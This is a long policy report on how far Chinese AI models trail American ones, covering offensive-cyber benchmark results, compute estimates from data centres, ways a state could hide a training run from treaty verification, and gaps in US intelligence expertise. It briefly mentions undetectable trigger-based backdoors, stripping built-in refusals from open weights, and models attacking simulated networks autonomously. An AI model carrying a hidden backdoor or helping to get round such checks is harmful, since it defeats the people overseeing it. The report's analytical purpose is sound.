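The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a way through, so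 success there is weaker evidence that a model could attack a well-run company.

The two institutes worked quickly, which limited how much they could learn. K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. ExploitBench scores are also less stable than their stated precision implies. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on the benchmark two weeks earlier, with an error of about one point, and neither document explains why the new score differs. The ranking of the Chinese models looks solid, though. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private testing firm Irregular, also found K3 well ahead of GLM-5.2 but unable to solve the firm's hardest set of tasks.

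None of this establishes how good K3 is at anything else. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5, a stronger American model, on 12.

A slower evaluation can test more things. CAISI took 36 days to evaluate an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which was released in November 2025 and was the best Chinese model at the time. It scored 93 percent on one mathematics test, where GPT-5 scored 92, but only 40 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where GPT-5 scored 74. When CAISI asked it political questions, its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Few people seemed to be using the model. A month after release, it had a tenth as many downloads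 as R1 had at the same age.

### Why the estimates of the gap differ

Other groups also estimated the capability gap in 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's separate index for cyber tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

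| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's tests, as CAISI reads them | V4 Pro, general ability | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May | V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
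| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Mozilla, September | Open-weight models, length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days at release of weights, 93 days on 3 December |

Some of these figures measure different things. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, and Raschka puts the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier. Epoch AI's seven months is an average over several years, so it includes the wide gaps of the early years. The estimates also cover different models, and a strong release can suddenly cut the gap.

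Even for a single model, the measured lag depends on the end date used. K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October, 53 days later, and published the weights on 4 November, which gives a lag of 64 days. Measured to 3 December, the lag was 93 days, because K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model.

The conversion from points to months makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI's four-month estimate corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on its index. But it also finds that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months. It compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

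The frontier advances in jumps, so a model's score usually falls between those of two earlier frontier models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 that August. An analyst would estimate a lag of five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, or more than eight counting from GPT-5. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which also includes GPT-5.5's score.

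Some sources give the gap as a percentage instead of in months. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. Even a small difference near the top of a test can be significant. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 scores 90.4 percent and GPT-5.5 scores 95.5 percent, so V4 makes more than twice as many mistakes.

The cyber estimates agree most closely. CAISI and UK AISI both matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, and UK AISI found a longer gap of nearly seven months on the simulated networks. Barry's estimate for the autumn is at the upper end of the same range. For general ability, an official would do better to ask which tasks each estimate covers than to pick a number from the table.

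### Objections to the official tests

V4's measured deficit depends heavily on tests that outsiders can't check. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so DeepSeek can't check the tasks or the scoring for mistakes. CAISI has promised a fuller description, which would help, but publishing the tasks would ruin the test. A trusted third party could examine them in private. Outsiders can already repeat the public tests on the same weights, and the hacking puzzles among those tests show part of the deficit.

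CAISI answers the charge of cherry-picking mainly by saying that it committed to the whole suite in advance instead of choosing benchmarks by their results. That is a good safeguard for the combined score, although readers have to trust CAISI on this unless it publishes the list beforehand. The safeguard doesn't cover how CAISI presents the results, and the chart it sets beside DeepSeek's results shows only benchmarks on which V4 trailed.

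The set of benchmarks also changes between evaluations. CAISI's July list for GLM-5.2 does not include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had one of its worst results. That change could account for part of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six.

The cost comparison is much narrower than the ability tests. CAISI found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model left after removing those that did much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token. This method is reasonable if a buyer wants the cheapest American substitute, but it excludes the expensive models that would make V4 look best. UK AISI compared V4 with Opus 4.5, which V4 had matched on short hacking tasks, and found that V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost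 $12.50. Both comparisons use advertised prices, which may not reflect what the models cost to run.

CAISI also works for a government with an interest in the result. The Commerce Department helps run the export controls meant to hold Chinese developers back, so officials who want to show that the controls work might welcome a large gap. But a small gap would help those who want the controls tightened, so it isn't obvious which result the pressure would favor.

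The published findings don't seem like propaganda, since CAISI called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release and found it harder to hijack than other open-weight models. UK AISI's similar result on cyber is better evidence because it used its own tasks, though the UK is an American ally and so not neutral. UK AISI also raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and still matched each Chinese model to the same American ones, which makes it less likely that the lower limit caused the gap.

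### What the tests cannot show

Such a test measures what a model did under one set of conditions. UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off but left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place. Anyone with the weights can remove those refusals and might get more out of the model than CAISI did.

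Test scores reveal little about how a developer made a model. V4's results would look the same whether DeepSeek had used lawful chips or smuggled ones. Testers also cannot rule out a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, because they would see it only if they happened to use the trigger.

A developer can also weaken a model before publishing it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber abilities before release. Even so, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched an American model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot may still have an unweakened version, which neither institute can test.

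## What can be learned about a program whose models are out of reach?

Developers keep stronger models than the ones they release, and outsiders sometimes find out only because a developer tells them. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, charted the company's progress since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Within hours, the Chinese technology site 机器之心 pointed out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the charts end with three internal models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

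American analysts can't count on a Chinese company doing them the same favour. They may also want to know about a model that an army runs on its own network, or about a project that nobody has announced. If a commercial model is unreleased, they at least know the company, some of its staff and probably its data centres. A military project may leave contracts, but a hidden one may leave little evidence except its electricity use and chips that can't be accounted for.

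### What public records can establish

Much of the evidence is open to anyone who reads Chinese and knows where to look, but every kind has gaps.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Which methods a team understands, and sometimes which chips it used | Results the team chose not to publish |
| Patents | Which inventions a company wants to protect | Whether anyone uses them |
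| Job advertisements | The skills a group wants, and where | Whether it found the people |
| Procurement notices | What a military unit wants to buy, and often from whom | Secret contracts, and whether the product works |
| Company records | Owners, investors and subsidiaries | Informal control |
| Satellite images | A site's size, cooling equipment and rate of construction | What the chips are doing |
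| Power connections | A ceiling on the number of chips | How many chips are there and how hard they work |
| Chip shipments | A rough limit on a country's stock of foreign chips | Smuggled and home-made chips, and the final user |

Counts of documents are easier to inflate than counts of buildings. For example, Chinese local governments subsidised patent applications for years, so a count of AI patents partly measures the subsidies. Job advertisements are better evidence of plans, because recruiting engineers costs money. If a company advertises for someone who can keep 10,000 chips working together, it probably has a cluster of about that size or expects to get one, but the advertisement doesn't show which.

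Procurement notices are among the best public sources on military AI. In 2021 Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed about 66,000 purchasing records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. They found 343 contracts for AI equipment, including systems to analyse intelligence, predict machinery failures and help autonomous vehicles recognise targets. They estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They also identified 273 suppliers, only about 8 percent of which were on American sanctions or export-control lists.

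The list of suppliers is the most solid of these findings, since a published contract names the winner. The spending estimate is weaker, because the researchers had to allow for contracts they couldn't see, and the most sensitive purchases are the least likely to appear on a public website. The records also predate today's language models. A similar study now could go further if a notice specified an open-weight model, because analysts could download and test it, though they would still miss whatever the army had added.

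### Counting data centres

The most detailed public inventory of Chinese AI computing is Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). Strider sells intelligence that it gathers from open sources, and SCSP is the Special Competitive Studies Project, the research group where Chip Usher works. Strider searched Chinese-language sources for "intelligence computing centers" and "supercomputing centers". It kept those that a Chinese organisation owned, that had become public before March 2025, and that authoritative Chinese sources described as serving machine learning or similar work. It found 207, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. An analyst at an institute tied to China's industry ministry had counted more than 250 built or under construction by mid-2024, so either Strider missed some or the two counts used different definitions.

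Strider found capacity figures for 184 of the sites, which total more than 750 exaflops. One exaflop is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. The Chinese government's target for AI computing in 2025 was 105 exaflops, and Strider and SCSP conclude that China will exceed it. That may well be right, but the total includes sites that had only been announced. Capacity figures are also hard to compare, because a chip typically performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

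A finished data centre may also stand idle. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a Chinese government research centre's finding that privately held servers were using less than 5 percent of their processor capacity, and reports that experts were warning of a glut. The figure covers general-purpose processors, so it doesn't show how busy the AI chips were, but it suggests that some builders were responding more to official enthusiasm than to customer demand.

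Strider and SCSP also found that at least 88 of the 856 organisations involved in the build-out had documented ties to the Chinese armed forces, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. A supplier could be counted for dealing with a sanctioned company even if it did no military work, so the count is more useful for choosing sites to examine than for estimating how much computing the armed forces use.

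Strider's method can miss hidden programs because it starts from public descriptions. Epoch AI relies more on physical evidence. It combines satellite images with permits and company statements, and estimates a site's power partly from the size and number of its cooling units. This can catch a site that its owner has described misleadingly, but it is slow and leaves gaps. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models competition between states, took 19 American and Chinese projects from Epoch AI's list but dropped eight because a figure for compute, power or cost was missing.

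The list also goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a seven-month-old estimate of the largest site is likely to be half the current figure. The same page reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so a country's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its leading developer's next training run.

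### From megawatts to training compute

To estimate what a data centre's owner could train there, an analyst who has found the site in a satellite image first needs to know its power capacity. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) found that power capacity closely tracks floor area at large American data centres, with an average of 1,625 watts per square metre. At that density, a building of about 61,500 square metres has a capacity of 100 megawatts. AI data centres have more power capacity per square metre than ordinary ones, so this method would tend to underestimate their capacity. The electrical substation is a better guide if the analyst can identify its equipment.

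The second step is to convert power into chips. Analysts often use Nvidia's H100 as a common unit. With its share of cooling and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts can run about 71,000 of them. Published assumptions differ slightly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses 1.3 kilowatts, which gives 77,000 chips, while *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) implies about 1.5 kilowatts, or 67,000 chips.

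An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. In practice it achieves only part of that, because chips wait for data and for each other. If the chips run at 40 percent of their maximum speed for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, the training compute is

71,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

The satellite image supports only the number of chips, and that only roughly. The 40 percent and the 90 days are assumptions. Other reasonable choices give these results, in units of 10²⁶ operations:

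| Share of maximum speed | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.37 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 0.73 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 2.7 | 5.5 |

The highest figure is 15 times the lowest. Better data on other developers would narrow the range only a little, because few publish what share of their chips' peak computing speed they use in training. Epoch AI had such estimates for just 22 models when it analysed what was driving the growth of training compute. DeepSeek's 23 percent for V3 is near the bottom of the range.

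The table also assumes that the site has H100s, that it uses all of them for one model and that no other site helps. An error in any of these assumptions would widen the range further. The calculation can still rule out some claims. With the same chips and 16-bit numbers, a 10-megawatt site running at 50 percent for six months would reach only 0.55 × 10²⁶ operations, so an analyst could dismiss a rumour that its owner had trained a 10²⁶-operation model using only that site.

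### What the right figure would say about ability

Suppose the analyst learns that the true figure is 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. In the 40 percent case, the 100-megawatt site could supply 10²⁶ operations in 41 days, and the 3.3 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek used for V3 in less than a day and a half.

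Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the compute it takes to train Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic is an American company that sells its models openly, so outsiders should find it far easier to assess than a Chinese military laboratory. One outsider, Vladimir Nesov, explained his own mistake on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion that backslashN (2026) opened in *backslashN's Shortform*. He had estimated that the computing behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models was equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips, a figure that had to fit Anthropic's prices. After the announcement he guessed 25,000. To make the new figure fit, he changed his assumptions about the number format, the chips' efficiency and the amount of training data, none of which he could observe.

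Methods improve too fast for compute to be a stable measure of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale, with a formula much like CAISI's. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, which means that a developer needs about a sixth as much compute to reach the same ability a year later. A model that took 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations would then take 0.37 × 10²⁶, the same as the lowest figure in the table. An analyst whose knowledge of a rival's methods is a year out of date could therefore be wrong by a factor of six, even with a perfect count of operations. The sixfold estimate is also uncertain because it depends on figures for training compute. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models, the true gain is larger.

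A model's ability also depends on what its developer does after pretraining, the main stage in which it learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on the index, against 149 for o3. The tests behind the index vary in set-up, so a gap of three points may mean little, but one of 12 is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now do much more reasoning training, distillation and generation of artificial data, which official ways of counting compute often leave out.

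Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, but McCandlish also wants regulators to lower the threshold for large developers' models from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. That makes the disclosure more believable. The disclosure may not apply to other developers, since McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals and admits to not having their data.

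Compute still matters, as McCandlish also stressed. If two developers have equally good methods, the one with ten times the chips can run more experiments and serve more users. But finding that a rival has a surprisingly small cluster is little reassurance until someone has also examined its methods.

### How well could a state hide a training run?

Frontier models are hard to hide mainly because they need so many chips. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think governments can probably see a good deal of each other's projects while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn this could change. Kaplan's figures suggest it is changing. On LessWrong, backslashN called the figures bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters, and another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than the designers of one such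 plan had assumed. Nesov thought this depended on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, which may be more than most Claude models used.

Much of the published work on detection comes from people designing such treaties. Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips rather than searching for secret data centres. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. A search for a single enormous building might find nothing, because a developer can spread one training run over many sites.

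*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) shows how far chip tracing can go with public information. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million. If all of those were H100s in one country's secret data centres, they would fill 14 sites of 100 megawatts each. This is a very loose upper limit, since ordinary buyers presumably own most of the untraced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s difficult to conceal but doesn't rule one out. The smallest site that intelligence agencies could find depends on their combined methods, which are mostly secret.

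Another approach is to look at power use. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* considers an evader who hides clusters of about 20,000 chips inside large American industrial sites. Each cluster would draw about 30 megawatts, and the study assumes that a site needs an average load of at least five times that to disguise one. It then calculates how many randomly chosen sites inspectors would have to visit for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cluster.

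Suppose inspectors visit randomly chosen sites from a list of 100 possible hosts and want a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden cluster. They need 95 visits if one host has a cluster, 45 if five do, and 25 if ten do. Splitting a training run into more pieces therefore makes the project easier to discover, even though each piece is easier to disguise.

The 95 percent target is a political choice. By the study's reasoning, a state will cheat only if the gain times its chance of escaping detection exceeds the penalty times its chance of being caught. At a 95 percent chance of detection, the gain would have to be more than 19 times the penalty. But China has signed no such treaty, so it faces no agreed penalty for an undeclared cluster, and American inspectors can't visit its factories. An agency would have to choose a few suspicious sites and study them from outside.

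*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five methods that a government can use without another government's permission, and a way to defeat each. Infrared cameras can pick up the heat from chips, but the operator can put the data centre underground or pump the heat into a lake. Power records may reveal a large load, unless the data centre is inside a power station. Customs records miss domestically made chips, and shell companies can disguise payments in financial records. Insiders may talk, but the state can keep the team small. Defeating all five methods at once is much harder, because moving a data centre underground, for instance, means hiring builders who might talk.

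Ordinary-looking industrial buildings are probably a bigger worry than exotic hiding places, since deliveries and staff would attract no attention there. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-class chips under the sea, but that large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult there. China has an underwater AI centre about 30 yards down off Hainan, but it is no secret. The Washington Times reports that it supports DeepSeek-based assistants that can handle about 7,000 conversations a second, which is a different job from training a frontier model.

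### What secret sources could add

Secret collection could supply many of the numbers that the compute estimate has to assume. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could obtain another country's grid data by espionage. Hourly readings from a data centre's power supply might show when a long training run began and ended, which would narrow the sixfold uncertainty about its length. The readings would be less useful for showing what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could distinguish training from other work if a well-resourced state tried to disguise the training.

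People working on the project could answer many more questions. They know which chips arrived, how often the run failed and how the model scored, and some may know what the government wants it for. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims about models, development practices and chip production. Intercepted messages could provide similar information, with the advantage that their writers don't know an analyst is reading them. A copy of the weights would help most, because testers could then run the hidden model as they ran DeepSeek V4.

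All these sources can mislead. An informant may exaggerate, know only one part of the project or work for the other side. Intercepts can pick up officials boasting to their superiors. Recruiting informants is also harder than the analogies in the treaty literature imply. Wasil and colleagues point to the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information and awarded $83 million to three people who exposed misconduct at Merrill Lynch. The law supported those informants, but a Chinese engineer who tells a foreign government about a military project commits a crime that can carry the death penalty.

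The treaty designers nonetheless rely on intelligence agencies to back up their schemes. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect national agencies to look for attempts to evade the rules and report them to an international body, as they do for nuclear technology. No public work has measured how well the agencies would do this for AI. A government that found a covert project might keep quiet to protect its source, so the lack of public discoveries is weak evidence either way.

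### What China withholds

China has made several open sources harder to reach. In April 2023 CNKI, its main academic database, cut off many foreign institutions from its theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Around the same time Wind, a financial data company, restricted foreign clients' access to some company records, and websites that republish China's company register blocked visitors from abroad. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American think tanks, including CSET, had helped prompt the restrictions. A revised counter-espionage law took effect in July, extending the definition of spying to cover any documents or data related to national security.

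Foreign researchers can sometimes get around a block with help from someone in China, but the law makes helping them more dangerous. The restrictions also make trends harder to interpret. If an analyst finds half as many military AI contracts as the year before, the army may be buying less or publishing less.

Selective disclosure can mislead even when every statement is true. In 2021 Western specialists reported that China had two supercomputers faster than any on the Top500, the international ranking, but had not entered either. An official who relied on the ranking would have thought that China was falling behind. But that year a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, one of the highest awards in supercomputing, with a paper on work done on one of the machines. Papers remain useful even when a government has grown more secretive, partly because scientists want credit. That motive is weaker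 in companies that make money from their methods, and may be absent in military laboratories.

A government that knows its papers have foreign readers could also use them to deceive. It might let researchers publish outdated methods, or encourage companies to announce data centres they don't intend to build. Analysts can protect themselves by checking claims against evidence that is harder to fake, such as a high-voltage line or a delivery of transformers. They also need to trace each claim to its origin, because a dozen articles about a new data centre may all repeat one press release from the city that hopes to host it.

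### Open sources inside the agencies

The American government has monitored foreign broadcasts for intelligence since 1941, but its agencies have tended to treat open sources as background to their secret reporting. This is sensible, since officials can read a newspaper themselves and rely on the agencies for what they can't find elsewhere. But it works less well for AI, because few officials can read a Chinese technical report and pick out a hint like the one about R1 in the V3 paper.

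None of the large agencies has open-source work as its main job. The CIA has housed the intelligence community's centre for it since 2005. In 2024 ODNI and the CIA published a strategy that calls open-source intelligence the "INT of first resort" ("INT" is the ending of the abbreviations for kinds of intelligence collection). Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, has argued that open-source work will remain second-class as long as it sits inside organisations that prize secrets. This is the main argument for proposals to give it its own agency.

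Private firms already collect some of this information. Strider and SCSP's inventory lists the addresses, status and capacity of Chinese data centres. The Washington Times noted that such details usually interest military and intelligence officials most, but the inventory is openly aimed at business readers. An agency can buy such data, but it then depends on the seller's definitions. To judge whether an "intelligence computing center" in Gansu could train a frontier model, the agency still needs someone who can read the Chinese documents and understands how a training cluster works.

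## How short of machine-learning expertise are the agencies, and why?

No American intelligence agency publishes how many of its analysts have trained a large AI model, or how many could follow a technical paper about one. Total staff numbers are classified too. The evidence for a shortage comes from official inquiries, testimony to Congress, admissions by agency leaders and recruitment drives. Much of it is about people who can use AI in intelligence work, which is a different skill from judging what a foreign developer has built.

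### The evidence for a shortage

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, said in its final report of March 2021 that a lack of talent was the government's most conspicuous AI deficit and the biggest obstacle to buying, building and fielding AI for national security. The commission mainly examined whether the armed forces and intelligence agencies could adopt AI. An agency that lacks the staff to do so probably also lacks the staff to assess Chinese models, though this is an inference.

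*Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (National Academies, 2022) examined how the agencies keep up with science in general. Its committee relied on interviews, workshops and members' experience, so the report is better on causes than on numbers. The committee found that one ODNI office worked on technology that American agencies could use, while two smaller offices followed foreign science and technology and reported to a different deputy. It thought this split kept the agencies from forming a coherent picture.

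Fist told Congress in April 2025 that assessing foreign models takes people who have worked on frontier-scale ones. Such people are often in their twenties, and almost all work outside government. The median age of federally employed scientists and engineers is over 45, compared with 25 on the Manhattan Project and 28 on Apollo. The age comparison is weak evidence, because the federal figure covers every kind of scientist and engineer and is a poor guide to any one office at the CIA. The point that model builders work outside government is much stronger, since companies train the frontier models.

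Agency leaders have since admitted part of the problem. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in September 2026 that the agency needs more scientific and technical expertise, according to the news site MeriTalk. In five years Ellis wants a small, elite workforce with "more technical background than it has today". Yet the CIA was meeting all its hiring goals and bringing in its largest class of operations officers in 20 years, so it doesn't lack recruits in general. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images, also wants recruits with AI skills and is retraining current staff, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Want to join NGA?*

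Understanding adversaries' AI capabilities is part of the CIA's AI strategy, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*. In Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis also said that the agency had doubled its intelligence reporting on foreign technology. That suggests more effort, but it doesn't show how many machine-learning experts the agency has, and the reports also cover semiconductors, cloud computing and cybersecurity.

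### Why such people are hard to hire and keep

Pay is the most obvious cause. In 2025 the general federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 a year. In December of that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, on top of salary. Intelligence agencies can pay some specialists more than the general scale allows, but nowhere near what OpenAI pays. Fist suggested basing a team of experts at NIST partly because its pay scales are relatively high for the government.

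Some engineers would take a large pay cut for work they thought important but may not be willing to wait for it. The National Academies found that hiring decisions are slow and that security investigations can stretch the process to many months or even years. An engineer who applied in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, and waited 18 months would have started in March 2026. By then DeepSeek had released R1 and CAISI had evaluated two generations of Chinese models. Recruits must also accept limits on foreign travel and contacts, and some must submit their writing for government review for the rest of their lives. The National Academies considered lifelong review a particular problem for academics who might otherwise come for a year or two.

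Rotating staff between agencies can both build and weaken expertise. One science manager told the National Academies that about 20 percent of staff were typically on assignment to other agencies, and some agencies require such a rotation for promotion. The National Academies committee considered rotation a proven way to improve technical knowledge, which seems right if a specialist goes to a laboratory or a company. But at that rate, an office with five people who follow Chinese models would typically have one away, and that person may be unfamiliar with the latest models on returning.

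Specialists who stay can lose touch with their field. The National Academies found no dedicated funding for international scientific cooperation, including travel, and reported that managers may not see visits to foreign researchers as a necessary expense. Britain and other close allies felt less restricted. Secrecy can also keep a specialist in one compartment from sharing an insight with a colleague in another. The agencies' top science managers meet in a committee, but some of them said its discussions only "skim the surface".

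Hardware is another limit. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an analyst would need nine chips just to hold the model. An agency can rent chips on a commercial cloud, as CAISI does, if the model is public, but it needs chips on a classified network if the model is stolen or the test questions are secret.

Buying such equipment used to be slow. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe said that the agency had taken up to 24 months to acquire a major new technology and at least nine more to assess its security. The whole process often took three years or more. Under new rules, the CIA made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, and it aims to complete most of them within six months each. Ratcliffe didn't say how many involved AI hardware, so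 the public can't tell whether analysts now have enough chips.

Experts will fall behind without practice, even if they are well paid and have plenty of chips. Someone who left an AI company in the summer of 2024 might never have trained a reasoning model, and a year later every leading developer was making them. Agencies can teach the theory in courses, but they don't train frontier models, so staff can't keep their practical knowledge current.

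### The cuts of 2025–26

The agencies were shrinking while their leaders were asking for more technical staff. ODNI had nearly 2,000 employees when Tulsi Gabbard became director in February 2025 and about 1,500 by mid-August, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). About 1,300 remained when Gabbard left in June 2026.

Bill Pulte, a housing regulator who took over as acting director, went further. The agency had cut about 200 jobs since June 1, according to data that the administration gave Congress in July (Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*, 2026). A week later, Pulte announced a 30 percent staff reduction and a fifth round of dismissals (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026). If he was counting from a staff of 1,300, about 900 people were left.

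Jay Clayton, the current director, is trying to reverse some of the cuts, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). He has so far concentrated on officers whom ODNI had borrowed from other agencies and sent back, according to the fuller account of that report in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026). Those officers never left the intelligence community, so it lost fewer experts than ODNI did, though the cuts may have weakened coordination between agencies.

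The damage to coordination is clearest at the National Intelligence Council, which produces the community's joint estimates. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that about 20 people were removed or chose to leave, including the senior officers who oversaw analysis on China, Russia and Europe. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports at least 21 dismissals. Curlee and Feinberg are former officials and fierce critics of the cuts, but their figure is close to the Inquirer's. Without a senior officer for China, a joint estimate of Chinese AI would have lacked the person best placed to make the agencies reconcile their views.

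ODNI also lost forecasting capacity when it abolished its Strategic Futures Group, which published a report on long-term global trends every four years. NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She’s Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office’s Staff* quotes ODNI's explanation that the group's latest draft broke tradecraft standards and promoted a political agenda. The draft isn't public, so outsiders can't check the accusation. Losing the group probably has little effect on estimates of how many months behind DeepSeek is, but more on forecasts of what a state would do with an AI lead ten years from now, which few other offices have time to consider.

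ODNI also closed its External Research Council, again alleging partisanship, and planned to merge the National Intelligence University into the Pentagon's National Defense University, CBS News reported. ODNI said closing its Human Capital Office, which it called a slush fund for diversity programs, would save about $150 million a year. The effect on technical recruitment is hard to judge from outside.

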